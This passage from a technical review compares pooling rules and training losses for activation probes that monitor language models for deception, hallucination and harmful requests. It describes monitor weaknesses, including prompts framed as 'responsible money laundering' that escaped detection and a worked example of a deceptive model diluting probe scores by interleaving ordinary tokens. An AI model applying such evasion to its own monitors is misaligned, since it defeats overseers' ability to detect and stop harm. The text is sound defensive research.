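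The order of these steps mattered. When Fujikawa and Sato took the maximum of each number in the raw activations before applying the network, the maximum did worse than the mean in nine of the 12 pairs. The table shows AUROC averaged over the four datasets. The last column is HaMI, an earlier method that scores every token and averages the highest 10% of scores.

| Model | Mean of features | Maximum of features | Maximum of raw activations | HaMI |
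|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.847 | 0.866 | 0.838 | 0.825 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.882 | 0.897 | 0.883 | 0.870 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.879 | 0.900 | 0.864 | 0.876 |

HaMI is the closest of these methods to max pooling of token scores, because it uses a tenth of the tokens in each answer, and the answers averaged only 6 to 35 tokens, so that is a few tokens at most. It did worse than the mean of features in 11 of the 12 pairs. The two methods also differ in their network and training settings, so the pooling rule may not be the cause. But the study's main result is not evidence for taking the highest token score.

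Taking the maximum over raw activations can work well. Hazenoot and colleagues tested this on company reports and news. They suggest that it did best on social topics and governance because these were harder and depended on a few strong signals. They also warn that a maximum is more sensitive to outliers than a mean.

Fujikawa and Sato explain their result partly through training. When a probe learns from a feature averaged over T tokens, each token contributes only 1/T of the correction to the weights. With the maximum, the whole correction comes from the token where the feature was strongest. If a feature is active on 2 tokens out of 20, and its activations are of similar size, averaging shrinks the correction for that feature to about a tenth of its size under the maximum.

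Dilution should be worse in long answers, which should favour the maximum even more. Fujikawa and Sato tested this on answers with a median length of about 740 tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B, the maximum scored 0.783 and the mean 0.759, a difference larger than chance would explain. With Llama-3.3-70B, both scored 0.739.

The labels may explain why the advantage did not grow. An answer counted as hallucinated only if at least 10% of the names and other specific items checked in it lacked support. A typical answer had 13 or 14 such items, so one invented name was not enough. The labels therefore depended on the proportion of unsupported items, which a mean is well suited to estimating.

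### When a maximum is justified

A maximum fits a task in which the response counts as bad if any part of it is bad. If y_t is 1 for a bad passage and 0 for a good one, the correct label for the response is then

y = max(y₁, …, y_T)

A prompt that asks for help with a biological weapon is dangerous even if it also contains 50 pages of harmless biology. In Cunningham and colleagues' test, which is of this kind, the smoothed maximum clearly beat the mean.

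High-stakes conversations often don't fit this description, because the stakes depend on the whole situation. McKenzie and colleagues tried a plain maximum and the maximum of 40-token averages on such conversations. Both generally did worse than the mean and the two weighted averages in the study. They came close only on a test set of doctor-patient conversations, where the researchers suspect that specific words reveal the stakes. That set has just 86 examples, so the near tie is weak evidence.

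He et al. found a similar contrast. Their best window-based probe scored highest on weapons exchanges, which averaged about 3,000 tokens. On McKenzie et al.'s conversations, of about 300 tokens, it scored up to 1.4 points of log-space AUROC below the strongest alternative. The two kinds of data also differ in how precisely their labels define the harm, so length may not be the only reason.

One deliberate lie can make a whole report deceptive, so deception seems to fit the rule. But for the maximum to work, the token scores must also be highest at the lie, and Apollo's training does not reward a probe for singling out a false claim. That may be why the highest token score did worse than the average over all tokens in Parrack and colleagues' tests.

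There is little other evidence on maximum-based rules for deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) repeated their analysis of variance on Llama-3.3-70B and found that the choice of tokens explained only 0.3% of the variance, but again they did not test a maximum or a moving window. Neither they nor Parrack and colleagues tested a smoothed maximum with a probe trained to score the lie itself highest.

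## Weights that the probe learns: softmax and attention pooling

Mean pooling gives every token the same weight, and max pooling gives all the weight to one token. Softmax pooling and attention pooling fall between these, taking a weighted average that can emphasise a suspicious passage without discarding the rest of the response. Softmax pooling calculates each token's weight from its score, while attention pooling uses a second learned vector to calculate the weights.

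### Softmax pooling

For token scores s₁ to s_T, softmax pooling computes

α_t = exp(s_t/φ) / [exp(s₁/φ) + … + exp(s_T/φ)]

S = α₁s₁ + … + α_T s_T

The constant φ is the temperature. A very high temperature makes the weights almost equal, which gives the mean, and a temperature near zero gives the maximum. The toy responses show what happens in between:

| Temperature φ | A (ten-token lie) | B (innocent keyword) |
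|---|---|---|
| Very high (mean) | −0.75 | −0.97 |
| 5 | −0.37 | −0.90 |
| 2 | 0.95 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 3.43 | 3.02 |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 4.99 |
| Near 0 (maximum) | 4.00 | 5.00 |

At a temperature of 1, the ten lying tokens get 89% of the weight in response A, but the single keyword also gets 67% of the weight in response B. A still scores higher than B, but by only 0.41. A temperature of 2 separates the responses better, while below about 0.92, B scores higher than A.

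The effect of the temperature depends on the scale of the scores. If training doubles every number in w, all the scores double, and the weights become as uneven as if the developer had halved the temperature. A developer who fixes φ therefore doesn't fully control how close the rule comes to taking the maximum.

Unlike the mean and the maximum, softmax pooling can also lower a response's score when some token scores rise. At a temperature of 1, raising the scores of all 190 honest tokens in A from −1 to 0 lowers A's score from 3.43 to 2.97, because weight shifts from the lie to those tokens.

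### Attention pooling

An attention probe has two learned vectors. The value vector v scores each token, as w does in a linear probe, and the query q sets the weights:

α_t = exp(q·x_t) / [exp(q·x₁) + … + exp(q·x_T)]

S = α₁(v·x₁) + … + α_T(v·x_T) + b

Suppose q·x_t is 3 on the tokens of the lie and 0 everywhere else. Each token of the lie then gets about 20 times the weight of any other token, and A scores 1.57. The keyword in B gets no extra weight, so B scores −0.97, the same as under mean pooling. Softmax pooling would give the keyword extra weight, because the highest-scoring token always gets the most weight.

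A separate query can also make detection worse. If it gave more weight to ten of the honest tokens in A instead, A would score −0.87, lower than under plain averaging.

Many attention probes have several heads, each with its own query and value vector, and add up their outputs. EleutherAI, an AI research group, also gave each head a learned position weight p_h in *Attention Probes* (2025), so that

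α_{h,t} ∝ exp(q_h·x_t + p_h t)

When q_h and p_h are zero, the head computes the mean. As p_h grows, the head approaches last-token pooling. An attention probe can therefore reproduce or approximate either rule if training finds the right settings. For a model with 8,192 numbers per activation, an attention probe with one head has 16,385 parameters, about twice as many as a linear probe, and one with eight heads has about 131,000.

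A monitor can update an attention probe's score as the model generates text. For each head, it keeps running sums of exp(q·x_t)(v·x_t) and exp(q·x_t), and divides the first by the second. The result is a weighted average, so later honest text can lower the score. Kramár and colleagues found that attention probes trained on short prompts missed most attacks in very long ones.

### How the query and the value vector train each other

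The labels say only whether a whole response is bad, so the probe has to learn which tokens matter and how to score them at the same time. Writing s_t for v·x_t, the effect of a small change in each vector on the score is

∂S/∂v = Σ α_t x_t

∂S/∂q = Σ α_t (s_t − S) x_t

The first formula shows that the value vector learns mostly from tokens to which the query already gives high weight. The second shows that a bad training example moves the query towards tokens that score higher than the whole response, while a good example moves it towards tokens that score lower. If the query gives high weight to uninformative tokens early in training, the value vector learns whatever it can from them, which then tends to keep the query's weight on those tokens.

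The starting values therefore affect the result. EleutherAI starts with a query of zero and a random value vector. All tokens begin with equal weight, as in mean pooling, but the query's first moves depend on the random value vector. (If both vectors started at zero, every s_t would equal S and the query would not move at first.)

Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, proved that, with a fixed value vector and a suitable starting point, training moves the query towards a direction that separates one token in each example from the rest. The chosen tokens need not be the most informative overall, only more informative than certain tokens near them along the query's direction, so different starting points can lead to different choices. As training continues, the query grows longer and the weights concentrate on the chosen tokens. The proofs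 don't cover gradient descent on the query and value vectors together, which is how developers train attention probes.

*Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) reports this kind of concentration, often on a single token, in probes that predict the labels of short stories. The paper calls its rule softmax pooling, but a separate vector sets the weights, so it is attention pooling in the sense used here. Plain averaging also did poorly. The best rule by far dropped the exponential and used q·x_t/T as the weight, which can be negative. For a single label, the score is then the average of (q·x_t)(v·x_t), which is Goodfire's covariance pooling with k = 1.

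Kramár and colleagues measured the effect of the starting point by training each type of probe with 100 random seeds. The probes had to detect users' requests for help with cyberattacks, and the error was weighted so that false alarms on ordinary prompts counted most. For the mean-pooled linear probe, the error was 0.064 with the median seed and 0.061 with the best one. For the attention probe, the corresponding errors were 0.038 and 0.018. A developer can't identify the best seed in advance, and choosing the one that did best on separate validation data only reduced the attention probe's error to 0.035.

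Seeds mattered less on 12 public datasets where the training and test examples came from the same source. There, the attention probe's best seed had an AUROC just 0.007 above the median. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the results suggest that probes that look equally good on familiar data can behave quite differently on new data. One precaution that takes little compute is to train several probes and average their scores, as Bajwa and Poesio did with three seeds.

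### The high-stakes experiment

McKenzie and colleagues compared softmax and attention pooling with four simpler rules. Their probes detect high-stakes interactions, in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. These include requests for medical advice as well as harmful requests, so the target is neither misuse nor misalignment. The researchers also found that, in Llama-3.3-70B, higher stakes went with more deception in two datasets, AI Liar and a sandbagging test. They found no clear relationship in two others, and higher stakes went with less deception in a test about concealing a rule violation from an auditor.

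The training set contained about 8,000 synthetic examples. GPT-4o generated pairs of similar situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and then wrote messages that someone in each situation might send. In one pair, a coastal community pleads for help against a chemical plant that is dumping waste, and an anxious teacher wants to revive a school composting project. The messages vary in tone, length, style and language.

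The researchers removed ambiguous examples and many that contained giveaway words, but a classifier based only on word counts still labelled 88.9% of the training data correctly. A similar classifier did much worse than the attention probe on the test sets, so the probe had learned more than a list of alarming words.

The test sets differ considerably from the training data, which averages about 99 tokens per example:

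| Test set | Content | Examples | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations with an assistant | 2,984 | 276 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to elicit harm | 1,513 | 23 |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations with tool use | 734 | 804 |
| MT Samples | Medical reports | 604 | 785 |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 | 170 |
| MTS Dialog | Doctor-patient conversations | 86 | 328 |

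GPT-4o also labelled these. On a sample, human reviewers agreed with its labels 86.7% of the time and with each other 77.6% of the time.

All the probes used the same layer of Llama-3.3-70B. The six pooling rules were the mean, the last token, the maximum, the highest 40-token average, softmax pooling with a temperature of 5, and attention pooling with one head. Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best. The attention probe had an average AUROC of 0.916 over the six test sets, compared with more than 0.99 on held-out synthetic examples. Attention probes on two smaller models had nearly as high an average, at 0.913 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.887 for Llama-3.1-8B.

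### Which differences between the rules matter

The differences among the top three rules (attention, softmax and the mean) are too small to guide a choice. McKenzie and colleagues describe attention's lead over the other two as small. Attention did best on the development sets used to compare designs, but softmax scored slightly higher on the test sets.

The researchers trained each probe three times and calculated 95% confidence intervals from the variation between runs. Those intervals leave out the uncertainty from the limited number of test examples. By a standard approximation, the margin of error is about ±0.07 for an AUROC of 0.9 on the 86 doctor-patient conversations, and less than ±0.01 for an AUROC of 0.95 on the 2,984 assistant conversations. Both sets count equally in the overall average. Two rules tested on the same examples share some of this error, but a lead of about 0.01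 could easily disappear on new data.

Adding training data from the target setting helped much more than switching among the top pooling rules. In a summary of the work, McKenzie and colleagues report that adding 32 labelled examples from that setting raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97.

Last-token pooling, by contrast, did consistently badly. McKenzie and colleagues think this is because judging the stakes often requires the context of the whole conversation. Sarfati and colleagues point out that the last token's activation reflects that context only in compressed and filtered form. Pooling across tokens can therefore recover information that the last token's activation has lost.

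A mismatch between training and testing may have added to the problem. The training examples are single messages, while the test sets include long medical reports and conversations with many turns. The last token may therefore come at a different kind of ending from those in the training data. An average also includes many ordinary mid-sentence tokens, which should differ less between training and testing.

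Last-token pooling sometimes performs well. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* found it significantly better than mean or max pooling in 8 of 12 comparisons and never significantly worse, although a mismatch between training and scoring put max pooling at a disadvantage.

### Comparison with language-model monitors

McKenzie and colleagues compared their best probes with prompted and fine-tuned language-model monitors. The prompted monitors received the conversation and instructions to classify its stakes. To make the fine-tuned monitors, the researchers replaced the model's output layer with a classifier and trained the whole model on the synthetic data.

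The probes had a higher AUROC than the 1-billion-parameter models, both versions of Gemma-3-12B and the prompted Llama-3.1-8B, but a lower one than the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and the larger prompted models. The strongest monitor's lead over the probes is unclear because the paper reports the prompted Llama-3.3-70B's average as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another. Probes trained on 256 extra examples from the target setting outperformed every prompted monitor, but the researchers did not give the fine-tuned monitors those examples.

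By the paper's estimates, an 8-billion-parameter monitor needs about 16 billion operations per token, and a 70-billion-parameter one needs about 140 billion. The mean probe needs 8,192, and the softmax and attention probes need 16,384. Learned weights double the probe's computation, but the total is still negligible, so computation is no reason to prefer the mean.

McKenzie and colleagues also tried the probe as a first filter. They used a language model to score only the cases whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the two scores for each of those cases. With the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, checking 40% of cases worked as well as running that model alone on all of them.

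### Where attention gives little or no gain

EleutherAI tested attention probes on two small Google models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B, using two groups of classification tasks. The first group contained 11 datasets, including banking questions, news articles, product reviews and attempted jailbreaks. None of them tests for deception by the model. The second group came from an earlier study, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*.

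On the first group, mean pooling generally beat last-token pooling. An attention probe with one head had mixed results against the mean, while one with eight heads was usually more accurate. On the second group, last-token pooling generally beat the mean. An attention probe with one head also beat the mean there, but even one with eight heads was not clearly better than last-token pooling, and the results were noisy. An attention probe converges to last-token pooling as its position weight grows, so when it is less accurate than last-token pooling, the cause is its training.

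EleutherAI concludes that attention probes mostly perform about as well as whichever simpler rule suits the dataset. They could still be useful to a developer who doesn't know in advance where the evidence will appear.

How well researchers train the simpler probe can matter as much as the pooling rule. EleutherAI's mean probes did better when trained with LBFGS than with the algorithm used for the attention probes. The eight-head attention probe always beat mean probes trained with its own algorithm, but only usually beat those trained with LBFGS.

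Kramár and colleagues found an even larger effect on their 12 public datasets. Their attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.814 for their linear probe and 0.944 for a logistic regression from earlier work. They attribute the linear probe's poor result to training settings chosen for much larger probes. The attention probe appears to gain 0.161 over the linear probe, about five times its gain over the well-trained logistic regression.

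Even the smaller gain may not be due to attention. The attention probe of Kramár and colleagues first passes each activation through a small neural network, which can pick up patterns that a linear probe misses. The probe scored 0.94 on a dataset of everyday moral judgements, compared with 0.86 in earlier work, and the researchers suggest that the network explains the difference. On TruthfulQA, the probe barely beat logistic regression, at 0.94 against 0.93.

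### Do the weights show where the misbehaviour is?

A high attention weight means only that a token strongly influences the average, so the weights don't reliably show which passages are suspicious. McKenzie and colleagues show this with two harmful requests. In one about laundering money, the words "money" and "launder" have both high weights and high value scores, so the probe correctly classifies the request as high-stakes. In the other, "jammer" has a high value score, but the probe classifies the request as low-stakes because the largest weights fall on "research" and "purposes", which have low value scores.

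In the training formulas, harmless examples move the query towards their lowest-scoring tokens, which may explain why this happens. The query can therefore learn to pick out reassuring words as well as alarming ones. Someone could exploit this by adding harmless-sounding language to a prompt. The researchers found that prompts advocating "responsible money laundering" could escape detection.

A developer investigating an alarm should therefore look at the weight and the value score together. If the pooling step leaves out token t, the response's score changes by

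−α_t(s_t − S)/(1 − α_t)

A token with a large weight has almost no effect if its value score is close to the response's score. With several heads, the developer can add up each token's contributions, α_{h,t}(v_h·x_t), across heads. Summed over all tokens, these totals equal the response's score minus the constant b.

Even an exact breakdown doesn't locate the misbehaviour, because a token's activation also reflects earlier text. The token that contributes most to the score could be the full stop after a false sentence, or a later word that depends on that sentence. EleutherAI found the weights only sometimes informative. On a dataset of short biographies, for instance, they fell on words related to gender. The weights became more evenly spread as the number of heads grew. Neither EleutherAI nor McKenzie and colleagues compared the weights with passages that people had marked as harmful or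 deceptive, which would directly test whether the weights locate misbehaviour.

### Small training sets

When McKenzie and colleagues reduced the training data, the mean probe did best. Softmax and attention pooling needed more examples to reach their full performance. Extra parameters can't fully explain this, because a softmax probe has no more parameters than a mean probe.

A likely reason is that uneven weights make a probe rely on fewer tokens. The effective number of tokens in a weighted average is 1/(α₁² + … + α_T²). For either toy response, this is 200 with mean pooling, but softmax pooling with a temperature of 1 reduces it to about 13 for A and 2 for B. With so few tokens contributing, a chance association between one word and the label can strongly affect training.

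Attention adds a further risk, because the query can give the most weight to a different kind of token in each example. Bajwa and Poesio trained their deception probes on about 490 short texts. If each text has seven usable tokens, as in their printed example, ranking one chosen token above the other six in every text imposes about 2,940 conditions on the query. The query has 4,096 adjustable numbers, so for almost any set of activations it could satisfy all these conditions, whichever tokens are chosen. A perfect fit to the training data would then be no evidence that the query gives the most weight to the tokens where deception shows up.

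Mean probes can overfit too, since 4,096 weights are enough to fit almost any labelling of 490 averaged activations. Both kinds of probe rely on a penalty on large weights to prevent this. EleutherAI chose the strength of the penalty separately for each dataset, by training on part of the data and testing on the rest. This helps keep the probe from fitting accidents in individual examples, but not from learning a quirk of the whole dataset, such as a phrase that appears only in the dishonest replies.

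## Training token scores from whole-response labels

Attention and softmax probes learn from labels on finished responses, and the simplest way to use them is to score a response once it is complete. A monitor that can stop a harmful answer has to judge it while the model is still writing, which is called streaming detection. But the training labels usually cover the whole exchange and don't mark where the harm begins. Almost all the evidence on how to train streaming monitors comes from harmful requests and the answers to them, not from deception by the model.

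### Why an innocent opening drifts towards 50%

The obvious method is to give every token the label of its exchange and train on the tokens separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues show what goes wrong. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless text. One goes on to give instructions for a weapon, so its label is 1, and the other stays harmless, so its label is 0. The activations in the shared opening are identical, so the probe must give each opening token the same score z in both exchanges. Together, the two copies of a token add

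−log σ(z) − log(1 − σ(z))

to the training loss. This sum is smallest when σ(z) = 0.5, so training pushes the harmless opening towards a 50% probability of harm. More generally, if a share q of the exchanges with this opening turn harmful, training pushes the opening towards q.

A score of 50% is correct as a forecast of how the exchange will end, but the monitor has to detect whether anything harmful has appeared yet. If innocent openings score 50%, the operator has to raise the threshold to avoid blocking them, and the monitor then misses harmful passages that score only slightly above 50%.

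Apollo's deception probe is also trained on tokens that take the label of their whole example, but it largely avoids this problem because the instruction to lie or be honest affects the activations from the first word of the reply. If a model decided to lie only halfway through a report, the activations at the start would not reflect that decision.

### Multiple-instance learning

Multiple-instance learning trains a model on groups of "instances", called "bags", where only the bags have labels. *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection* (2018) credits the modern form of the problem to Dietterich and colleagues. The standard assumption is that a bag is positive if and only if it contains at least one positive instance. For a monitor, the response is the bag and its tokens, or short windows of tokens, are the instances.

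Researchers who detect sounds in recordings face the same problem, because marking when each sound starts and stops is tedious. In *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions*, Wang, Li and Metze (2018) trained networks on about 50,000 ten-second clips. The labels listed which of 17 vehicle and warning sounds each clip contained, but not when they occurred. Each network gave every frame i a probability y_i, and a pooling rule combined these into a probability y for the clip. The researchers then tested the networks on 488 clips that did have timings.

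All figures are percentages. Precision is the share of flagged one-second segments that contain the sound, and recall is the share of segments containing the sound that the network flags. F1 combines precision and recall, and is calculated here over whole clips.

| Pooling rule | F1, whole clip | Precision, segments | Recall, segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 45.3 | 49.0 | 27.7 |
| Mean | 50.0 | 36.0 | 48.5 |
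| Linear softmax | 49.5 | 45.6 | 42.0 |
| Exponential softmax | 48.5 | 38.2 | 48.6 |
| Attention | 49.2 | 36.8 | 44.2 |

The mean did best on whole clips, but almost two thirds of the segments it flagged did not contain the sound. When a clip contains a siren, training with the mean raises the score of every frame, including those without the siren. Training with the maximum adjusts only the highest-scoring frame, so the network can miss other occurrences of the sound. Exponential softmax, which is the rule from the previous section applied to probabilities, also raises the score of every frame in a positive clip, but it raises low scores less.

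Linear softmax weights each frame by its own probability:

y = (y₁² + … + y_n²)/(y₁ + … + y_n)

In a clip that contains the sound, training with this rule raises frame scores that are above y/2 and lowers those that are below it. Wang, Li and Metze recommend it because it produces similar numbers of false positives and false negatives.

In attention pooling, negative examples move the weight towards low-scoring frames. A clip without the sound can therefore get a low overall score while training leaves a few high-scoring frames uncorrected. A live monitor that raised alarms based on an attention probe's value scores could have the same problem.

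Multiple-instance methods also work on language models, at least for detecting errors. In Fujikawa and Sato's tests of hallucination detection on long answers, all four methods that learned from every token beat all three that used a fixed position. For the smaller Llama model, the weakest of the four had an AUROC of 0.711, compared with 0.647 for the best fixed-position probe. For the larger one, the figures were 0.663 and 0.637. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* similarly found that probes trained on all the tokens in a statement usually tracked its truth better than probes trained on the last token.

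### A loss that ignores the opening

Cunningham and colleagues keep the label of the whole exchange but change how much each position counts in training. They first average the token scores over 16-token windows, as described earlier. Writing z̄_t for the average of the window that ends at token t, the loss for an exchange with label y is

L = Σ w_t ℓ(y, σ(z̄_t)), where w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ)/Σ exp(z̄_u/τ)

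Here ℓ is the ordinary logistic loss, τ is a temperature, set to 1, and the sum in the denominator runs over all windows u. This method resembles softmax pooling, but it computes a loss at every position and averages the losses, whereas softmax pooling averages the scores and computes one loss from the result. The probe therefore learns to make a prediction at every point in the exchange.

For example, suppose a harmful exchange opens with 180 innocent windows that score −4, followed by 20 harmful windows that score +4. These are the scores a monitor should give. With equal weights, the loss is 3.62, almost all of it from the opening, so training would push the opening's scores up. With softmax weights, the opening gets 0.3% of the weight and the loss is 0.03, so the probe can score the opening as harmless and still have a low loss.

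The weighting deliberately favours high scores rather than scores far from zero in either direction. In the example, every window's score is 4 away from zero, so weighting by distance from zero would weight all the windows equally and bring the loss back to 3.62.

The same softmax weights increase the loss from false alarms in harmless exchanges. If a keyword raises the scores of 16 windows to +2 while the other 184 stay at −4, the loss is 0.19 with equal weights and 2.07 with softmax weights. The larger loss matches how the monitor works in practice, because a single alarm is enough to block the rest of a response.

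The method relies on the probe already scoring the harmful passage above the rest of the exchange. If all the windows in a harmful exchange score about the same, they get about the same weight, and training raises the opening's score along with the rest. If an innocent window scores highest, training raises that window's score most. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, criticises the loss for this reason and proposes weighting all positions equally until the predicted probabilities have spread out, then gradually shifting the weight to high-scoring positions.

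### How much the loss helps

The earlier ablation by Cunningham and colleagues showed that the probe works best with both the smoothing and the softmax weights. The probe did worse when it used fewer of the model's layers, or windows much shorter or longer than about 16 tokens.

They also tried a loss based on the running maximum, the highest probability so far. This suits a live monitor, which stops the response at the first alarm, but the loss corrects only the highest-scoring position. A version that began with ordinary per-token training and gradually moved to the running maximum also did worse than the softmax-weighted loss.

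The 1.4% attack success rate reported earlier may be slightly too low. The researchers judged the harmfulness of each complete answer but counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged the answer at any point, even if much of the harmful content had already appeared.

Ant Group's comparison is useful because it comes from outside Anthropic and keeps the data, the monitored model and the probe's structure the same. It also tests where in a response the scores rise. In most existing datasets, harmful responses are harmful almost from the start, so a monitor can do well by reacting to the user's request. Ant Group therefore built a benchmark in which a long harmless passage often precedes the harmful text, and some harmful requests receive a safe refusal. The table compares equal weights, Ant Group's reproduction of the softmax-weighted loss, its own modification, and *Kelp* (2025), a streaming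 method with a recurrent probe.

| Training method | F1, whole response | AUROC, whole response | AUROC, individual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.854 | 0.974 | 0.923 |
| Softmax-weighted loss | 0.865 | 0.988 | 0.948 |
| SingProbe | 0.873 | 0.989 | 0.948 |
| Kelp | 0.863 | 0.991 | 0.919 |

The F1 scores are averages over eight sets of finished responses, and the AUROCs are averages over two versions of the new benchmark and one older benchmark. The softmax weights helped most on individual tokens, as expected from the argument about shared openings. Ant Group's modification made almost no further difference there, so the noise early in training does not seem to have a lasting effect. Kelp had the best AUROC for whole responses and the worst for tokens, another case in which a method was good at detecting harm but not at locating it.

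### The probe in a deployed system

Anthropic uses the probe as the first stage of a two-stage system. The probe monitors every exchange as the model writes. When its score crosses a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A false alarm from the probe therefore uses some compute but doesn't by itself block the user, so the threshold can be low. In a month-long trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra compute at roughly 1% of that used to run Claude Opus 4.

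The final score still includes the probe's score because the probe and the classifier make different errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempted attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores correlated with each other. Averaging the scores of a probe and a small classifier stopped more attacks than averaging the scores of two classifiers.

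People trying to break the complete system made about 198,000 attempts over some 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. That is the lowest rate of the four systems in the paper, but one case is weak evidence of an improvement. An earlier two-stage system without a probe had five such vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, equivalent to fewer than two in 198,000. The saving in compute is much clearer, because the new system needs only about an eighth as much.

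The refusal rate of 0.05% is far below the 0.38% of Anthropic's original classifiers but slightly above the 0.036% of the earlier two-stage system. The probe on its own also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

### Requiring several windows to agree

He et al. try to reduce these false alarms. They argue that a few high-scoring windows can determine the outcome under a softmax-weighted loss, which makes the probe more likely to rely on keywords. They change the training in two ways.

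The first change is top-K pooling. It averages the K highest window scores and computes a single loss from the result:

S = (1/K) × (sum of the K highest z̄_t)

They use 16-token windows and K = 8. With 10-token windows, which are easier to check by hand, the lie in response A produces one window that scores 4.0 and two windows at each of 3.5, 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0. The top eight average 3.0. In response B, ten windows contain the innocent keyword and each scores −0.4, so the top eight average −0.4.

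Top-K pooling ranks the two responses correctly but separates them less well than the single highest window, which gives 4.0 and −0.4. The windows overlap, so one keyword fills all eight places. When K is smaller than the window length, the same word can raise the scores of all the top windows, although He and colleagues describe the rule as requiring several windows to support a prediction. The monitor switches to an exponential moving average in live operation, so the benefit of top-K pooling must come from how it shapes the token scores in training, where it spreads each correction over more tokens than a single window does. Results improved when the researchers raised K from 4 to 8 and worsened at 16.

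The second change is a penalty on uneven evidence:

V = Σ p_t(z̄_t − μ)²/Σ p_t, where p_t = σ(z̄_t/2)

Here μ is the average of the window scores with the same weights p_t. The penalty is a variance that gives more weight to high-scoring windows, so a harmless exchange with a sharp spike has a higher penalty than one with level scores. The complete loss is

L = ℓ(y, σ(S)) + 0.01 × (1 − y) × V

The factor (1 − y) removes the penalty from harmful exchanges, where uneven scores are often correct. In the toy responses with 10-token windows, V is about 0.02 for the innocent response and 1.5 for the one with the lie, so applying the penalty to both would mainly discourage the probe from detecting the lie. The researchers say that the penalty encourages neighbouring windows to agree, but shuffling the windows would leave V unchanged. Only the averaging within windows makes neighbouring scores similar.

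### Results on weapons and on high-stakes conversations

The table shows log-space AUROC in percent for requests about chemical weapons, on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters.

| Training method | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-weighted loss | 78.9 | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| … with penalty on harmless examples | 79.3 | 74.4 | 77.3 |
| … with penalty on all examples | 79.1 | 73.8 | 77.1 |
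| Top-K pooling | 81.0 | 75.5 | 77.6 |
| … with penalty on harmless examples | 81.7 | 76.2 | 78.1 |
| … with penalty on all examples | 81.0 | 74.7 | 77.0 |

Top-K pooling gained 1 to 2 points over the softmax-weighted loss, and the penalty added less than 1 point. On Llama, the top-K results varied between training runs with a standard deviation of more than 2 points, so none of the differences on that model is conclusive. He et al. also added the penalty to a third method, which uses attention within windows. The pattern was still consistent across the three methods and three models. In all nine cases, penalising only harmless examples was better than both no penalty and penalising all examples.

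The gains were much larger for biological weapons. The complete method raised log-space AUROC on Llama from 65.35% to 82.15%, so the 16.8% improvement mentioned earlier is in percentage points. The headline gain of 35.55% in detection at a 1% false-alarm rate is probably in percentage points too, although the paper doesn't specify.

Most of this improvement comes from the second of the two biological test sets, which contains both harmful and harmless conversations about biology. The first contains attempted attacks and ordinary chat. On Qwen3, the method gained about 7 points on the first set and 32 on the second. On Gemma 2, it gained 1 and 27. This supports the claim that the method reduces reliance on keywords, because vocabulary alone separates attacks from ordinary chat much better than it separates harmful from harmless biology conversations. However, ordinary softmax pooling over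 the finished exchange did almost as well on the second set with Gemma 2, at 73.1% compared with 74.0%.

On the high-stakes conversations of McKenzie et al., the method fell slightly behind the best alternative and beat the softmax-weighted loss by only 0.3 to 1.1 points. Shorter texts, which He et al. partly blame, are a doubtful explanation, because the method's results differed between two datasets of similar length. Medical reports and conversations with tool use both average about 800 tokens. On Llama, the method had the best score of six on tool use, at 55.6%, but scored 79.9% on medical reports, compared with 88.5% for the mean and 90.3% for attention. Signs of seriousness often appear throughout a medical report, which favours rules that use every token.

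### Keywords, expert conversations and adaptive attackers

To test reliance on keywords directly, He and colleagues wrote 448 plainly innocent prompts, such as crossword clues and requests to correct a typo, around 64 alarming biological terms. Every probe and a fine-tuned language model did worse on these prompts. The new method reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, beating the softmax-weighted loss by 1.5 AUROC points on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen3.

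Long expert conversations remain difficult because top-K pooling handles sustained technical language no better than smoothing does. In one failure, most of the probes flagged a user who wanted advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game in which the player spreads a disease.

The researchers also did not test attackers who know how the probe works and adapt to it. Such an attacker could mix harmless text into a harmful request to lower the window averages. A deceptive model with information about its monitor could in principle do the same in its responses. If one ordinary token followed each of the ten lying tokens in response A, and no token's score changed, the response's top-K score with 10-token windows would fall from 3.0 to 1.5.

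### Labelling shorter passages

Developers can avoid part of the problem by labelling units smaller than the whole exchange, but such labels take a lot of work to produce. *SingProbe Technical Report* describes how the streaming monitor Qwen3Guard-Stream gets them. A language model continues the response several times from each token, and the share of unsafe continuations indicates how risky the text is at that point. *NExT-Guard* (2026) argues that monitors trained on token labels also overfit badly, and instead extracts token-level warnings from the internal features of safety classifiers trained only on complete responses.

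Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, assigned labels to chunks of intermediate size. A language model divides each conversation into chunks that contain one request, action or explanation, then labels each chunk by answering a fixed set of policy questions. If the answers leave the label uncertain, the chunk stays unlabelled and serves only as context. A chunk can include both a harmful command and the reasoning that led to it, so training doesn't penalise the probe for high scores during the reasoning. The researchers labelled over a million chunks for training and used the softmax-weighted loss within each one.

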